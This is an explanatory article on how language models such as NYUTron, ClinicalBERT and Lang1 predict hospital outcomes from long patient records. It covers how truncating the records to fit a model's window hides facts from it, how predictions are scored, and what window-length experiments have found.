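# Language models that predict hospital outcomes from long patient records, and what truncation hides from them

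## Patient records, outcome prediction and the limit on what a model can read

A patient record is the file a hospital builds up on each person it treats. Doctors have long used parts of it to estimate what will happen next, for instance with scores that turn a few vital signs and laboratory values into a risk of death. Researchers now also use language models, which are neural networks that learn from text or sequences of medical codes to predict tokens, the small units into which software splits its input. From a patient's record, such a model can estimate the chance that the patient will die, need a ventilator or start a certain drug.

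Patient records are often too long for the model to take in, or too expensive to process in full, so someone has to choose which parts to include. Most studies describe this choice in a line or two of the methods section, though it determines which facts about the patient can affect the estimate.

### What a record contains

An intensive care unit produces several kinds of data. Monitors and nurses record vital signs about once an hour. Laboratories report blood chemistry and culture results, pumps and pharmacies log drugs, and billing staff assign codes for diagnoses and procedures. Together these form the structured record. Staff also write clinical notes in free text, including an admission note, nursing notes through each shift, doctors' progress notes and readings of scans. At the end of the stay, a doctor writes a discharge summary covering all of it.

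Even short stays produce large records. In MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive care patients, the average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). In the same database's notes, Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues counted an average of 11,135 tokens per admission and a median of 6,437 (2020, *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*). The average is higher than the median because a minority of records are very long.

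Notes also vary in length and in how often they appear. Hsu and colleagues found that a nursing note averages 241 tokens and a discharge summary 2,195. Nearly every admission has a discharge summary (96.7%), but only 18% have a physician's note. Over a lifetime, two neighbouring entries may be minutes or years apart. Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context Clues* that the sickest patients, for whom hospitals most want predictions, tend to have the longest records. Any limit on length therefore affects these patients most.

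Much of the text in patient records is repeated. Billing repeats the same diagnosis from visit to visit, and staff paste yesterday's note into today's or let a template fill in the laboratory values. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) notes that when an input has to be shortened, this copied text takes up space that other facts could have used.

### MIMIC, the database behind much of the research

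Hospitals rarely share records, so much of the work in this field relies on one public source, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC). It holds de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers get access after taking a course on protecting human research participants and signing a data use agreement.

Version III covers 38,597 adults and 49,785 hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012. The median hospital stay was 6.9 days, and 11.5% of admissions ended in death. To protect identities, the curators shifted each patient's dates by a single random offset. This preserved the intervals between that patient's events, which are needed to study prediction.

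Version IV is newer and broader, covering emergency department and intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 431,231 hospital admissions in release 2.2. Patients died in hospital in 2.1% of these admissions, compared with 11.6% of the intensive care stays. The current release is larger, with about 546,000 hospitalizations according to *M3*, a paper on querying the database through a language model.

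MIMIC-IV has fewer types of free-text notes than MIMIC-III. PhysioNet, the archive that distributes MIMIC, lists 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports in version IV, but no nursing or progress notes. Researchers who want to follow the notes shift by shift have to use version III, which covers care that is now at least fourteen years old.

### The prediction task

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, give a compact statement of the task. Pick a patient *i*, a prediction time *t* and an event *e*. Let *y* = 1 if *e* occurs after *t* and before discharge, and *y* = 0 otherwise. The model must then estimate

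P(*y* = 1 | everything in patient *i*'s record up to *t*).

The clearest example of *e* is death in hospital. Other events include organ support, such as dialysis or mechanical ventilation through a breathing tube, and the start of a drug, such as a vasopressor, which raises dangerously low blood pressure. Turtel and colleagues illustrate the set-up with an invented patient with severe pneumonia, 48 hours into a hospital stay. The notes so far describe worsening oxygen needs but no breathing tube, and the question is whether the patient will need one. Later notes record that a tube was inserted that night, so *y* = 1.

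Unlike death, starting a drug requires a doctor's decision as well as a change in the patient's condition. A model that predicts vasopressor use well has therefore learned something about both low blood pressure and the habits of the unit's staff.

Some studies set *t* at 24 or 48 hours after admission, and Turtel and colleagues pick a random moment before discharge. Others set *t* at discharge and predict later outcomes, such as whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days.

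Whatever the prediction time *t*, the input must contain nothing from after it. Leakage is information in the input that reveals the outcome but would not have been available at *t*. The discharge summary is the obvious source, because its author already knows how the stay ended. Hsu and colleagues left out discharge summaries when they predicted death in hospital. They also left out diagnosis codes, which staff may have filled in afterwards.

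The same document can be fair input for another question. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) sets the prediction time at discharge and gives the model the discharge summary of a patient with cancer. Some summaries record a discharge to hospice, and in the lung cancer group 103 of 121 such patients died within 90 days. Hospice discharge is therefore a very strong predictor of death, but it isn't leakage, because a doctor would also know about it at the time of prediction. The study still repeated its analysis without the hospice patients, which is sensible because a model can score well on them even if it predicts poorly for everyone else.

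### Three ways to get a probability

Prompting takes the fewest resources of any method and leaves the model unchanged. The user gives an existing model the record and a question, and the model writes out a probability. Zero-shot prompting supplies only instructions with the record, while few-shot prompting adds examples of earlier patients whose outcomes are known.

In fine-tuning, developers continue training an existing model on the records of many past patients with known outcomes, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to bring its answers closer to what happened. They can adjust only some of the parameters. Ben Cheikh Larbi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes*, updated 0.05% of the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

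The remaining method leaves the language model unchanged and uses it only to turn each record into an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that represents the record. Researchers then train a simple classifier on the embeddings of past patients, often logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. Wornow and colleagues did this with the embedding of the last event before the prediction time. The classifier is quick to train, and the same embeddings can be used to predict many outcomes.

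Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues predicted death in intensive care from admission notes, and their results depended heavily on the method. On AUROC, a score explained below on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 reached 0.51 with an automatically optimised prompt and 0.86 after fine-tuning. BioClinical BERT, an older and far smaller medical model, reached 0.83 after fine-tuning. The Llama model has 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 respond to a prompt. It does show that a model can handle medical language and still give worthless probabilities.

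### Tokens, windows and budgets

A token is the unit a model processes. In text, it is a word or part of a word. In a coded record, it can be a whole medical event, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result in a given range. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once.

Context windows have grown much larger. BioClinical BERT takes 512 tokens, less than a quarter of an average discharge summary, and Llama 3.1 takes 128,000. In late 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1 million, either of which would fit the record of almost any single admission.

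Researchers and hospitals still truncate patient records, partly because long inputs take more computing power to process and partly because many of the models a hospital can run on its own machines are small. In practice, they choose a token limit, often far below the model's context window. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, under 2% of what it can accept, because their inputs needed no more.

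### Rules for cutting a record

Truncation cuts a record by a fixed rule so that it fits the window or the budget. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Making the Most Out of the Limited Context Length*, describe it as a function *s* applied before the model *f*, so the prediction is *f*(*s*(*x*)), where *x* is the full record. One can search for the best *s* just as one trains *f*, but most studies fix *s* in advance and train only *f*.

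**Keeping the first tokens** means discarding everything past the model's limit. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues did this for BioClinical BERT, which has a 512-token window. Their admission notes averaged 683 tokens, and they added 309 tokens of measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. After truncation, the notes averaged 195 tokens, less than a third of their original length.

AUROC nevertheless rose from 0.83 with text alone to 0.90 with text and measurements. The measurements alone gave 0.89, so they were more useful for prediction than the text they displaced. Llama 3.1, which had room for both in full, reached 0.91, but it is also a different and much larger model, so it is hard to tell whether the lost text would have helped.

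One way to shorten a record is to keep only the most recent tokens before the prediction time. Turtel and colleagues cap the input at 16,000 tokens and drop the oldest notes, and Wornow and colleagues feed their models the last events before that time. This method suits a patient whose condition changes by the hour. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) uses a variant that fills the input limit with the most recent sessions of the record, so the cut doesn't have to fall in the middle of a sentence.

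*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* shortens any discharge summary over 3,000 tokens to its first 2,000 and last 1,000 tokens, which was necessary for about half of the summaries. The stated reason for keeping the end is that it usually contains the hospital course, the final diagnoses and where the patient went after discharge.

Zheng and colleagues had tested that idea on 40,000 admissions from MIMIC-III. They slid a 512-token window along each note, fine-tuned a model at each of eleven positions, and measured how well it predicted readmission within 30 days. In discharge summaries, the beginning and end predicted readmission well, but text roughly 20% to 50% of the way through did clearly worse. Splitting the token budget evenly between the beginning and end raised the AUROC slightly compared with using the beginning alone, from 0.845 to 0.849,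 and from 0.864 to 0.869 with a 4,096-token model. Position made no real difference in nursing notes, so the advantage seems to come from how doctors lay out discharge summaries and may not carry over to a mix of different notes.

*A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps chosen sections in priority order, up to a limit of 3,000 characters, or around 700 tokens of English. Its software goes down a fixed list: chief complaint, history of the present illness, physical examination, medications, assessment and plan, laboratory results. It keeps each section whole if it fits in the space left, and stops when fewer than 100 characters remain. If it recognises no sections, it uses the first 3,000 characters.

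The task in that study is to name the main diagnosis category at discharge, not to forecast a later event, and the team first removed the closing sections that state the diagnosis. However, the published priority order omits two of the five sections that the team extracts from each discharge summary, "Brief Hospital Course" and "Pertinent Results". As written, the rule would drop both from any prompt that exceeds the length limit.

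No single order is likely to suit every question. When Hsu and colleagues compared note types at equal length, discharge summaries were the most useful for predicting readmission and nursing notes for predicting death in hospital. They also found that more text can make predictions worse. For readmission, a model trained on selected sentences, which made up 6.8% of all the tokens, did better than one trained on everything.

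### One admission under four rules

In an invented case, a woman is admitted with pneumonia, and by the morning of day 6 her notes total 40,000 tokens, more than three times the MIMIC-III average. Her progress notes are 3,000 tokens each, whereas *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* (2025) puts the average physician's note in MIMIC-III at 1,874. The model can read at most 16,000 tokens and must predict whether she will start a vasopressor before discharge.

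Three facts bear on the answer. The admission note lists her home drugs, including long-term prednisone, a steroid that can leave the body less able to maintain blood pressure under stress. On day 2 she had trouble breathing and needed extra oxygen, which a nurse described at length and the doctor wrote one line about. Last night her blood pressure fell to 84/46, and so far only the night nurse has written this down.

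The priority rule in this example takes the admission note, then progress notes from newest to oldest, then imaging reports, then nursing notes.

| Notes in time order | Tokens | First 16,000 | Last 16,000 | 8,000 from each end | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: admission note (**home drugs**) | 3,000 | kept | lost | kept | kept |
| Day 1: nursing and imaging | 5,000 | kept | lost | kept | lost |
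| Day 2: nursing and imaging (**trouble breathing**) | 5,000 | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| Day 2: progress note (one line on the **breathing**) | 3,000 | kept | lost | lost | kept |
| Day 3: progress note | 3,000 | lost | lost | lost | kept |
| Day 3: nursing and imaging | 3,000 | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Day 4: progress note | 3,000 | lost | last 1,000 kept | lost | kept |
| Day 4: nursing and imaging | 3,000 | lost | kept | lost | lost |
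| Day 5: progress note | 3,000 | lost | kept | lost | kept |
| Day 5: nursing and imaging | 5,000 | lost | kept | last 4,000 kept | 1,000 of imaging kept |
| Last night: nursing (**low blood pressure**) | 4,000 | lost | kept | kept | lost |

If the model receives only the first 16,000 tokens, the text shows that the woman was taking prednisone, a steroid, and struggled to breathe on day 2, but includes nothing after that. The most recent 16,000 tokens include her fall in blood pressure but not the prednisone or the breathing trouble, and they start in the middle of a progress note. Taking text from both ends keeps the prednisone and last night's blood pressure reading but loses the breathing trouble. Selecting text by priority keeps the prednisone and the doctor's one line about her breathing but drops the fall in blood pressure, which is probably the most urgent of the three facts.

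One could move last night's nursing notes up to second place, after the admission note. They take 4,000 tokens, which leaves 9,000, enough for the progress notes of days 5, 4 and 3. The day 2 note, which mentions the breathing trouble, then no longer fits. The model could still read about the breathing trouble if the doctor had pasted the day 2 line into each later note, but such copying is part of why the record is so long.

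Such gaps are awkward because they leave no trace. If the input contains no low blood pressure reading, the model cannot distinguish a stable night from a missing part of the record. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* at least marks where it removes text with an ellipsis in brackets.

### How to score the predictions

Three measures recur in this field, and they can disagree about the same model.

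AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counted as half.

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all patients, where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is the outcome. A lower score is better.

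Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk will have the event. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping patients with similar predictions, taking the gap between the average prediction and the actual event rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

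Suppose two models score the same ten patients. Both put the same five in a lower-scoring group, where one patient has the event, and the other five in a higher-scoring group, where four do.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the lower group (1 event in 5) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability for the higher group (4 events in 5) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.245 |
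| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |

Pairing each patient who had the event with each who did not gives 25 pairs. In 16 the patient with the event has the higher score, in 8 the scores tie, and in 1 the order is wrong, so AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80 for both models. Only Model A's probabilities match the observed event rates. Model B's differ from them by 0.4 in the lower group and 0.1 in the higher, an average of 0.25. Its Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that results from giving all ten patients a probability of one half. If a ward calls a doctor whenever the predicted risk exceeds 50%, Model A triggers five calls and Model B ten.

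Good calibration alone is not very useful either. A model that gives every patient the average risk has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of patients who have the event. For death in hospital, this is about 0.10 in MIMIC-III and 0.02 across all MIMIC-IV admissions, so Brier scores are comparable only on the same group of patients.

AUROC can also mislead when events are rare, because a model can raise many false alarms and still rank most pairs correctly. Only 7% of cases in Hsu and colleagues' readmission data were positive, so they also reported precision among the top-scoring 1% or 5% of patients, which is the share of those patients who were readmitted.

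## NYUTron, a hospital-trained model with a 512-token window

NYUTron is a language model that predicts a patient's outcomes from a single clinical note. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York health system with four hospitals and 350 outpatient sites, trained it on their own patients' notes and connected it to the live record system. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* that hospitals rarely use published prediction models, partly because most of them need structured data that someone must first find, extract and clean. They built NYUTron to use doctors' notes instead, which already exist and draw together much of what staff know about the patient.

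NYUTron follows the design of BERT, which Google introduced in 2018. BERT-type models are encoders, which produce embeddings rather than text. A small added layer turns the embedding into a score. NYUTron has 109 million parameters, about a seventieth as many as Llama 3.1, and a context window of 512 tokens.

In the first of two training stages, called pretraining, the team hid 15% of the tokens in a corpus of notes and trained the model to fill them in. The corpus holds 7.25 million notes (4.1 billion words) on 387,144 patients from 2011 to 2020. Doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners signed the notes, so the corpus apparently lacks what ward nurses write each shift.

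The team then fine-tuned the model for each task on notes labelled with their outcomes. Pretraining greatly reduced the number of labelled notes needed. For readmission, NYUTron reached an AUROC of about 0.75 with 10,000 labelled notes, while the same design without pretraining needed 100,000.

### Five tasks, one note each

NYUTron reads the discharge note to predict readmission. For the other four tasks, it reads the "history and physical", the note a doctor writes on admission. The scores below are from tests on notes written after the training period.

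| Task | Note | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge | 0.799 |
| Death in hospital | Admission | 0.949 |
| Length of stay, in four ranges | Admission | 0.787 |
| Comorbidity score, in ranges | Admission | 0.894 |
| Insurer's initial refusal to pay | Admission | 0.872 |

Length of stay and comorbidity have more than two possible answers, so their AUROC is based on comparing each answer with all the others. The comorbidity score, the Charlson index, adds up points for chronic diseases. Predicting it fills a gap in the record rather than forecasting an event, because 22% of admissions had no diagnosis codes from which to calculate it.

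For the other four tasks, the team also trained conventional models on structured data, and NYUTron's AUROC was 5.36% to 14.7% higher. But the conventional models used few inputs. The mortality model used 12 measurements and the patient's department. It lacked urine output, level of consciousness and whether the patient was on a ventilator, because the team could not get these from the record system. The readmission model used four facts, such as length of stay and recent emergency visits. NYUTron therefore outperformed models that used a small part of the structured record, which is a weaker result than outperforming models that used all of it.

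### Physicians, later patients and a live test

Six physicians and NYUTron predicted readmission from the same 20 discharge summaries, 11 of them from patients who returned within 30 days. The median physician caught half of the readmissions and NYUTron caught 9 of the 11. Both had a false positive rate of 11%, or one of the nine patients who did not return in that time. The difference of three or four patients is too small to show that the model is better than doctors. Readmitted patients were also overrepresented in the sample, since only about one in nine NYU patients returns within 30 days.

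In a larger test, NYUTron predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.841 on notes from the same years as its training notes, and 0.802 on notes from the seven months after the training period. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model would perform in use, because hospitals always apply a model to patients seen after its training period.

Performance also varied within the health system. AUROC for readmission was 0.90 in neurology but 0.64 for cancer patients in internal medicine, and it declined with each decade of age after 40. Models performed better at the Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals when the team fine-tuned them on local notes. NYU Langone Health attributes this to differences between the patient populations.

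From January to April 2022, NYUTron scored discharge notes as doctors signed them. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission within 30 days, and the model flagged 2,692 of these, or 82%. Its AUROC was 0.787, close to the result on past data. Precision was 20.6%, so about four in five alarms were false. These figures imply that the model flagged roughly 13,100 discharges, or 45% of them all. A hospital might be able to call that many people after discharge, but it could not keep them all in the hospital longer. A higher threshold would produce fewer alarms but miss more readmissions.

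The six physicians then reviewed 100 of the readmissions that the model had correctly predicted. They judged 61 unplanned and 27 preventable. If that sample is typical, the hospital would have to act on about 18 flagged patients to reach one whose readmission was preventable.

The model also assigned a much higher average probability to planned readmissions (82%) than to unplanned ones (32%). The task's definition of readmission includes both, but predicting a planned return, such as one for the next round of chemotherapy, has little value because doctors already know about it.

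Jiang and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated, but they divided every predicted probability by the largest one before drawing the calibration curves. The curves therefore do not show whether the original probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occurred.

The live test did not change any patient's care, so it could not show whether the predictions help patients. NVIDIA, NYU's partner in the project, later reported that the hospitals had applied the model to more than 50,000 discharges and emailed its predictions to physicians. The team was then planning a trial of interventions based on those predictions.

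### What 512 tokens leave out

NYUTron reads only the beginning of one note from each hospital stay. Its window holds 512 tokens, which the team estimates is about 400 words. Discharge notes average 960 words and admission notes 1,030, calculated from the team's word and note totals, so the model reads about 40% of an average note. In the live test, discharge notes averaged about 1,180 words, so the model could read about a third of an average one.

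An admission note usually opens with the patient's complaint and history and closes with the doctor's assessment and plan. A discharge note usually closes with the patient's drugs, condition and destination. A 400-word limit tends to remove these closing parts, although Zheng and colleagues found the end of a discharge summary useful for predicting readmission. A fall in blood pressure that a nurse recorded overnight can affect the prediction only if a doctor mentions it in the first 400 words of the note.

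The team tested the effect of length by cutting notes of at least 400 words to 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. AUROC rose as the model received more text, and the team concluded that a longer window could improve the predictions. The experiment could not show how far the improvement would continue, because the model cannot take more than 512 tokens.

During pretraining, the team instead split each long note into successive chunks of 512 tokens, so the model did learn from the later parts. A model can also process a note in chunks when making a prediction, as an earlier one had done.

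### ClinicalBERT and scoring a record in pieces

Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), in *ClinicalBERT*, trained a BERT model on MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days. They joined each patient's notes end to end, split the text into *n* pieces that fit the model, and calculated a probability of readmission from each piece. They then combined the highest probability, *P*max, with the average, *P*mean:

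P(readmission) = (*P*max + *P*mean × *n*/*c*) / (1 + *n*/*c*)

The constant *c* controls how quickly the weight moves from the highest score to the average as the number of pieces grows. The team chose *c* = 2 because it worked best on validation data.

Suppose a record's three pieces score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The highest score is 0.9, the average is 0.4, and *n*/*c* is 1.5. The combined probability is (0.9 + 0.4 × 1.5) / 2.5 = 0.6, which gives the highest score a weight of 40% and the average a weight of 60%.

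The formula combines the highest score with the average because each is unreliable alone. Many pieces contain nothing relevant to readmission, so a plain average would give too little weight to the few that do. With the highest score alone, one misread piece could determine the result, and the more pieces a record has, the more likely one is to score high by chance. Huang and colleagues report that the formula did 3% to 8% better than the plain average.

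The shift towards the average can hide an important event in a long record. If the three pieces above came with 17 more that each scored 0.1, the combined probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.21. It would fall by the same amount whether the piece that scored 0.9 was a false alarm or described the one event that matters.

Pooling also ignores order. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 suggest that a patient is getting worse, and the same scores in reverse suggest recovery, but both sequences give 0.6.

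A model that scores each piece separately also cannot connect facts that fall in different pieces. A blood creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL is normal, and 1.2 is near the top of the normal range for a man, but a rise from 0.8 to 1.2 within a week meets the usual definition of acute kidney injury. If the two values fall in different pieces, the model never processes them together. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may miss correlations within long notes.

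ClinicalBERT reached an AUROC of 0.714 on discharge summaries, compared with 0.692 for a BERT model without clinical pretraining. ClinicalBERT reached about 0.67 on notes from the first two or three days of a stay, when doctors can still change the course of treatment.

NYUTron, fine-tuned on MIMIC-III discharge notes, scored 0.670 for readmission. ClinicalBERT scored higher, but the two studies selected their patients differently, so the difference may not be due to the text beyond NYUTron's 512-token window.

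### Longer windows and a harder test

Developers have since built encoders that take in more text at once. A public benchmark based on MIMIC-IV is one test of whether they predict better. Models use the discharge note of a patient who spent time in intensive care to predict whether that patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The benchmark excludes patients who died in hospital and those whom the structured record lists as discharged to a hospice. The median note is almost 4,000 tokens long, so a 512-token window would cover about an eighth of it.

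Only 3.45% of the test patients died within the 30 days. The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted deaths that occurred) and recall (the share of deaths that the model predicted). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| Model | How it handles the note | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Counts words and ignores their order | 0.272 |
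| Convolutional network | Picks out short phrases | 0.289 |
| Hierarchical transformer | Encodes 512-token pieces, then compares the pieces | 0.278 |
| Mixtral, zero-shot | Reads up to 8,192 tokens | 0.205 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | Reads up to 32,000 tokens | about 0.32 |

Clinical-Longformer, an encoder with a 4,096-token window, could read slightly more than half of the notes in full. It scored below the bag-of-words model, the convolutional network and the hierarchical transformer, whether the researchers cut the beginning or the end of the longer notes.

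The hierarchical transformer deals with the main weakness of ClinicalBERT's formula by using a second encoder to process the embeddings of all the pieces together, so in principle it can relate an early event to a later one. For one patient with a brain injury, the model gave the most weight to a piece describing the intensive care stay and to the last piece, which described the patient's condition at discharge. But overall it did no better than a network that detects short phrases.

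One likely reason is that a few phrases carry much of the signal. The convolutional network, the hierarchical transformer and Mixtral all correctly predicted the same 29 deaths, and the notes for all 29 mentioned comfort care or an order not to resuscitate or intubate. A model can detect such phrases without modeling how the illness developed. Deaths are also a small share of the cases, so a more complex model has few examples from which to learn subtler patterns.

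GPT-4 scored highest and was given the full notes, but it is also much larger than the encoders, so the benchmark provides no evidence that a longer window alone helps. It also doesn't rule out a benefit on tasks where the course of the illness matters more.

### Lang1 and the case for small hospital models

Some developers extended the window, while others asked whether hospitals still needed their own models once general models could answer medical questions from a prompt. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with 345 million parameters substantially outperformed general models that were given only examples in the prompt.

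The NYU group later introduced Lang1, a family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text. The notes date from 2003 to 2023 and include pathology and radiology reports. Lang1 predicts the next token, as chatbots do, and each task is a multiple-choice question placed after the note. For instance, the probability of death is calculated from the model's scores for the letters that stand for "yes" and "no".

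The team tested the models on NYUTron's five tasks with notes from 2024. With zero-shot prompting, the best AUROC for in-hospital death was 0.942. On the other four tasks, scores ranged from 0.366 to 0.717, although the models included GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat the best prompted model on every task, by 1.66% for death and 23.66% for insurance denials.

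A comparison with Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of similar size, helps separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of clinical pretraining. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after fine-tuning on the task.

| Task | Lang1-1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.48 → 0.77 | 0.56 → 0.72 |
| Death in hospital | 0.56 → 0.96 | 0.62 → 0.95 |
| Length of stay | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.49 → 0.73 |
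| Comorbidity score | 0.54 → 0.90 | 0.52 → 0.88 |
| Insurance refusal | 0.43 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.85 |

Before fine-tuning, both models mostly performed close to chance, even though Lang1 had been trained on billions of words from the same hospitals. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. Clinical pretraining adds 1 to 5 points in this table, while the paper's abstract reports a larger margin over fine-tuned general models, 3.64% to 6.75%.

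The benefit of clinical pretraining was clearer when the team fine-tuned one model on all five tasks. Lang1's scores changed by no more than about a point, while Llama's AUROC for death fell from 0.95 to 0.79. Lang1 also did better on records from outside New York. After fine-tuning on NYU notes, it predicted readmission in MIMIC-III with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.608 for Llama.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that predicting the next token does not teach a model how notes relate to outcomes. The model apparently has to learn this from patients whose outcomes are known. As pretraining went on, Lang1 got better at answering questions about a text, but its AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed near or below 0.5. Jiang and colleagues estimate that pretraining Lang1-1B cost about $180,000, which a large health system can afford.

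The comparison with prompted models is less reliable than the one between the two small models. The team did not have GPT-4o's token probabilities, so for most tasks they asked each question ten times and counted the answers, which allows only eleven possible scores and produces many ties. To save money, they used 1,000 patients per task, of whom probably only about 18 died in hospital. They updated all of Lang1's parameters but froze most of the parameters in the largest model they fine-tuned, which had 70 billion. All the general models also predate 2026.

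Later evidence is mixed. *CliniBench* compared three fine-tuned encoders with 12 text-generating models and found the encoders consistently better at predicting discharge diagnoses from MIMIC-IV admission notes. *ClinicRealm* found that prompted models could beat fine-tuned BERT models. Vishwanath (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, reported that general models often did better than products sold for clinical decision support. That result is consistent with NYU's, because a model can have broad medical knowledge without having learned which patients at a given hospital tend to be readmitted.

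Lang1 can read more of a patient's note than NYUTron, which is limited to 512 tokens. Its 1-billion-parameter version accepts 2,048 tokens, enough for an NYU note of average length, and its largest version accepts 4,096. But for fine-tuning, the team cut every note to its first 512 tokens to keep the comparison with NYUTron fair, so the results don't show whether the rest of the note would have improved the predictions.

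## Testing window length from 512 to 16,000 events

The Lang1 results do not settle how much a longer window helps. To measure this on structured records, Wornow and colleagues at Stanford University trained 16 models of almost equal size on the same patients, with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens.

Each token in these records is one coded event, so a window of 512 tokens reaches much further back than it does in NYUTron. The median record in the training data has 121 events, which fits in any of the windows, but the mean is 1,364 and the longest record has 890,048. Window length therefore matters only for a minority of patients, though these tend to be the sickest.

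### How the experiment worked

The training data came from one academic medical centre and covered about 2.5 million patients and 3.5 billion events. The team sorted each patient's events by time and replaced each event with a token. For a laboratory result, the token also shows which tenth of the observed values the result falls in, so a very low sodium level and a normal one become different tokens. The vocabulary has 39,811 medical tokens, and any event outside it drops out of the record before truncation.

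Two of the four architectures, GPT and Llama, are transformers, the design behind most current language models. Mamba and Hyena are newer designs for long inputs. Every model has about 120 million parameters and learned to predict the next event by training on 2 billion tokens of patient records. The transformers had windows of 512 to 4,096 tokens, and the other two had windows of 1,024 to 16,384.

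The test was EHRSHOT, a public benchmark built on the records of about 7,000 Stanford patients. These records are long. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, count 41.7 million events in the benchmark, or about 6,200 per patient. Wornow and colleagues used 14 of its tasks, all yes-or-no questions:

- Three concern hospital outcomes: a stay of at least a week, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days.
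- Five ask whether the next laboratory result will be abnormal, for example whether sodium will be low.
- Six ask whether the patient will get a first diagnosis of a disease, such as lupus or pancreatic cancer, in the year after discharge.

Each model received the most recent events that fit its window. For a patient with 6,000 earlier events, a 512-token model would receive events 5,489 to 6,000, a 4,096-token model would receive events 1,905 to 6,000, and a 16,384-token model would receive them all. A logistic regression then predicted the probability of the outcome from the embedding of the last event. The regression always had 768 inputs, because the embedding is the same size for every window length.

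Each model used the same window length in training and testing. A difference in results between two window lengths therefore combines the effect of training on longer sequences with the effect of including more of the patient's record in the input at test time.

### Why long inputs are expensive

A transformer relates events to one another through a step known as attention. For every event, the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one event's query by another event's key gives a score for how relevant the second event is to the first. The model turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values:

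Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the events, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights.

A transformer computes *n* × *n* attention scores for a record of *n* events. That comes to about 262,000 scores for 512 events, 16.8 million for 4,096 and 268 million for 16,384, so a record four times as long takes sixteen times the work. GPT and Llama compare each event only with earlier ones, which roughly halves the number of scores, but the number still grows with the square of the record's length. Wornow and colleagues lacked the computing power to extend their transformers beyond 4,096 tokens.

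Mamba avoids the pairwise scores. It goes through the record in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, the state, which it updates at every event:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *x*ₜ + *B* *u*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ + *D* *u*ₜ

In these equations, *u* is the incoming event, *x* is the state and *y* is the output. The ten-thousandth event takes no more computation than the tenth, so a record four times as long takes four times as much computation.

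The drawback is that everything the model retains about the past has to fit in the state. Suppose the state were a single number, with *A* = 0.9 and *B* = 1. If an event added 1 to the state, only 0.5% of that effect would remain after 50 more events. With *A* = 0.999, 95% would remain, but so would 95% of the effect of every irrelevant event. Mamba addresses this by making the update depend on the incoming event. The model can then learn to keep a cancer diagnosis in the state for thousands of events, while a routine measurement has little effect on it.

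Hyena combines earlier events in a long weighted sum, with each event's weight depending on how many positions back it is. The computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the record.

### Length and architecture

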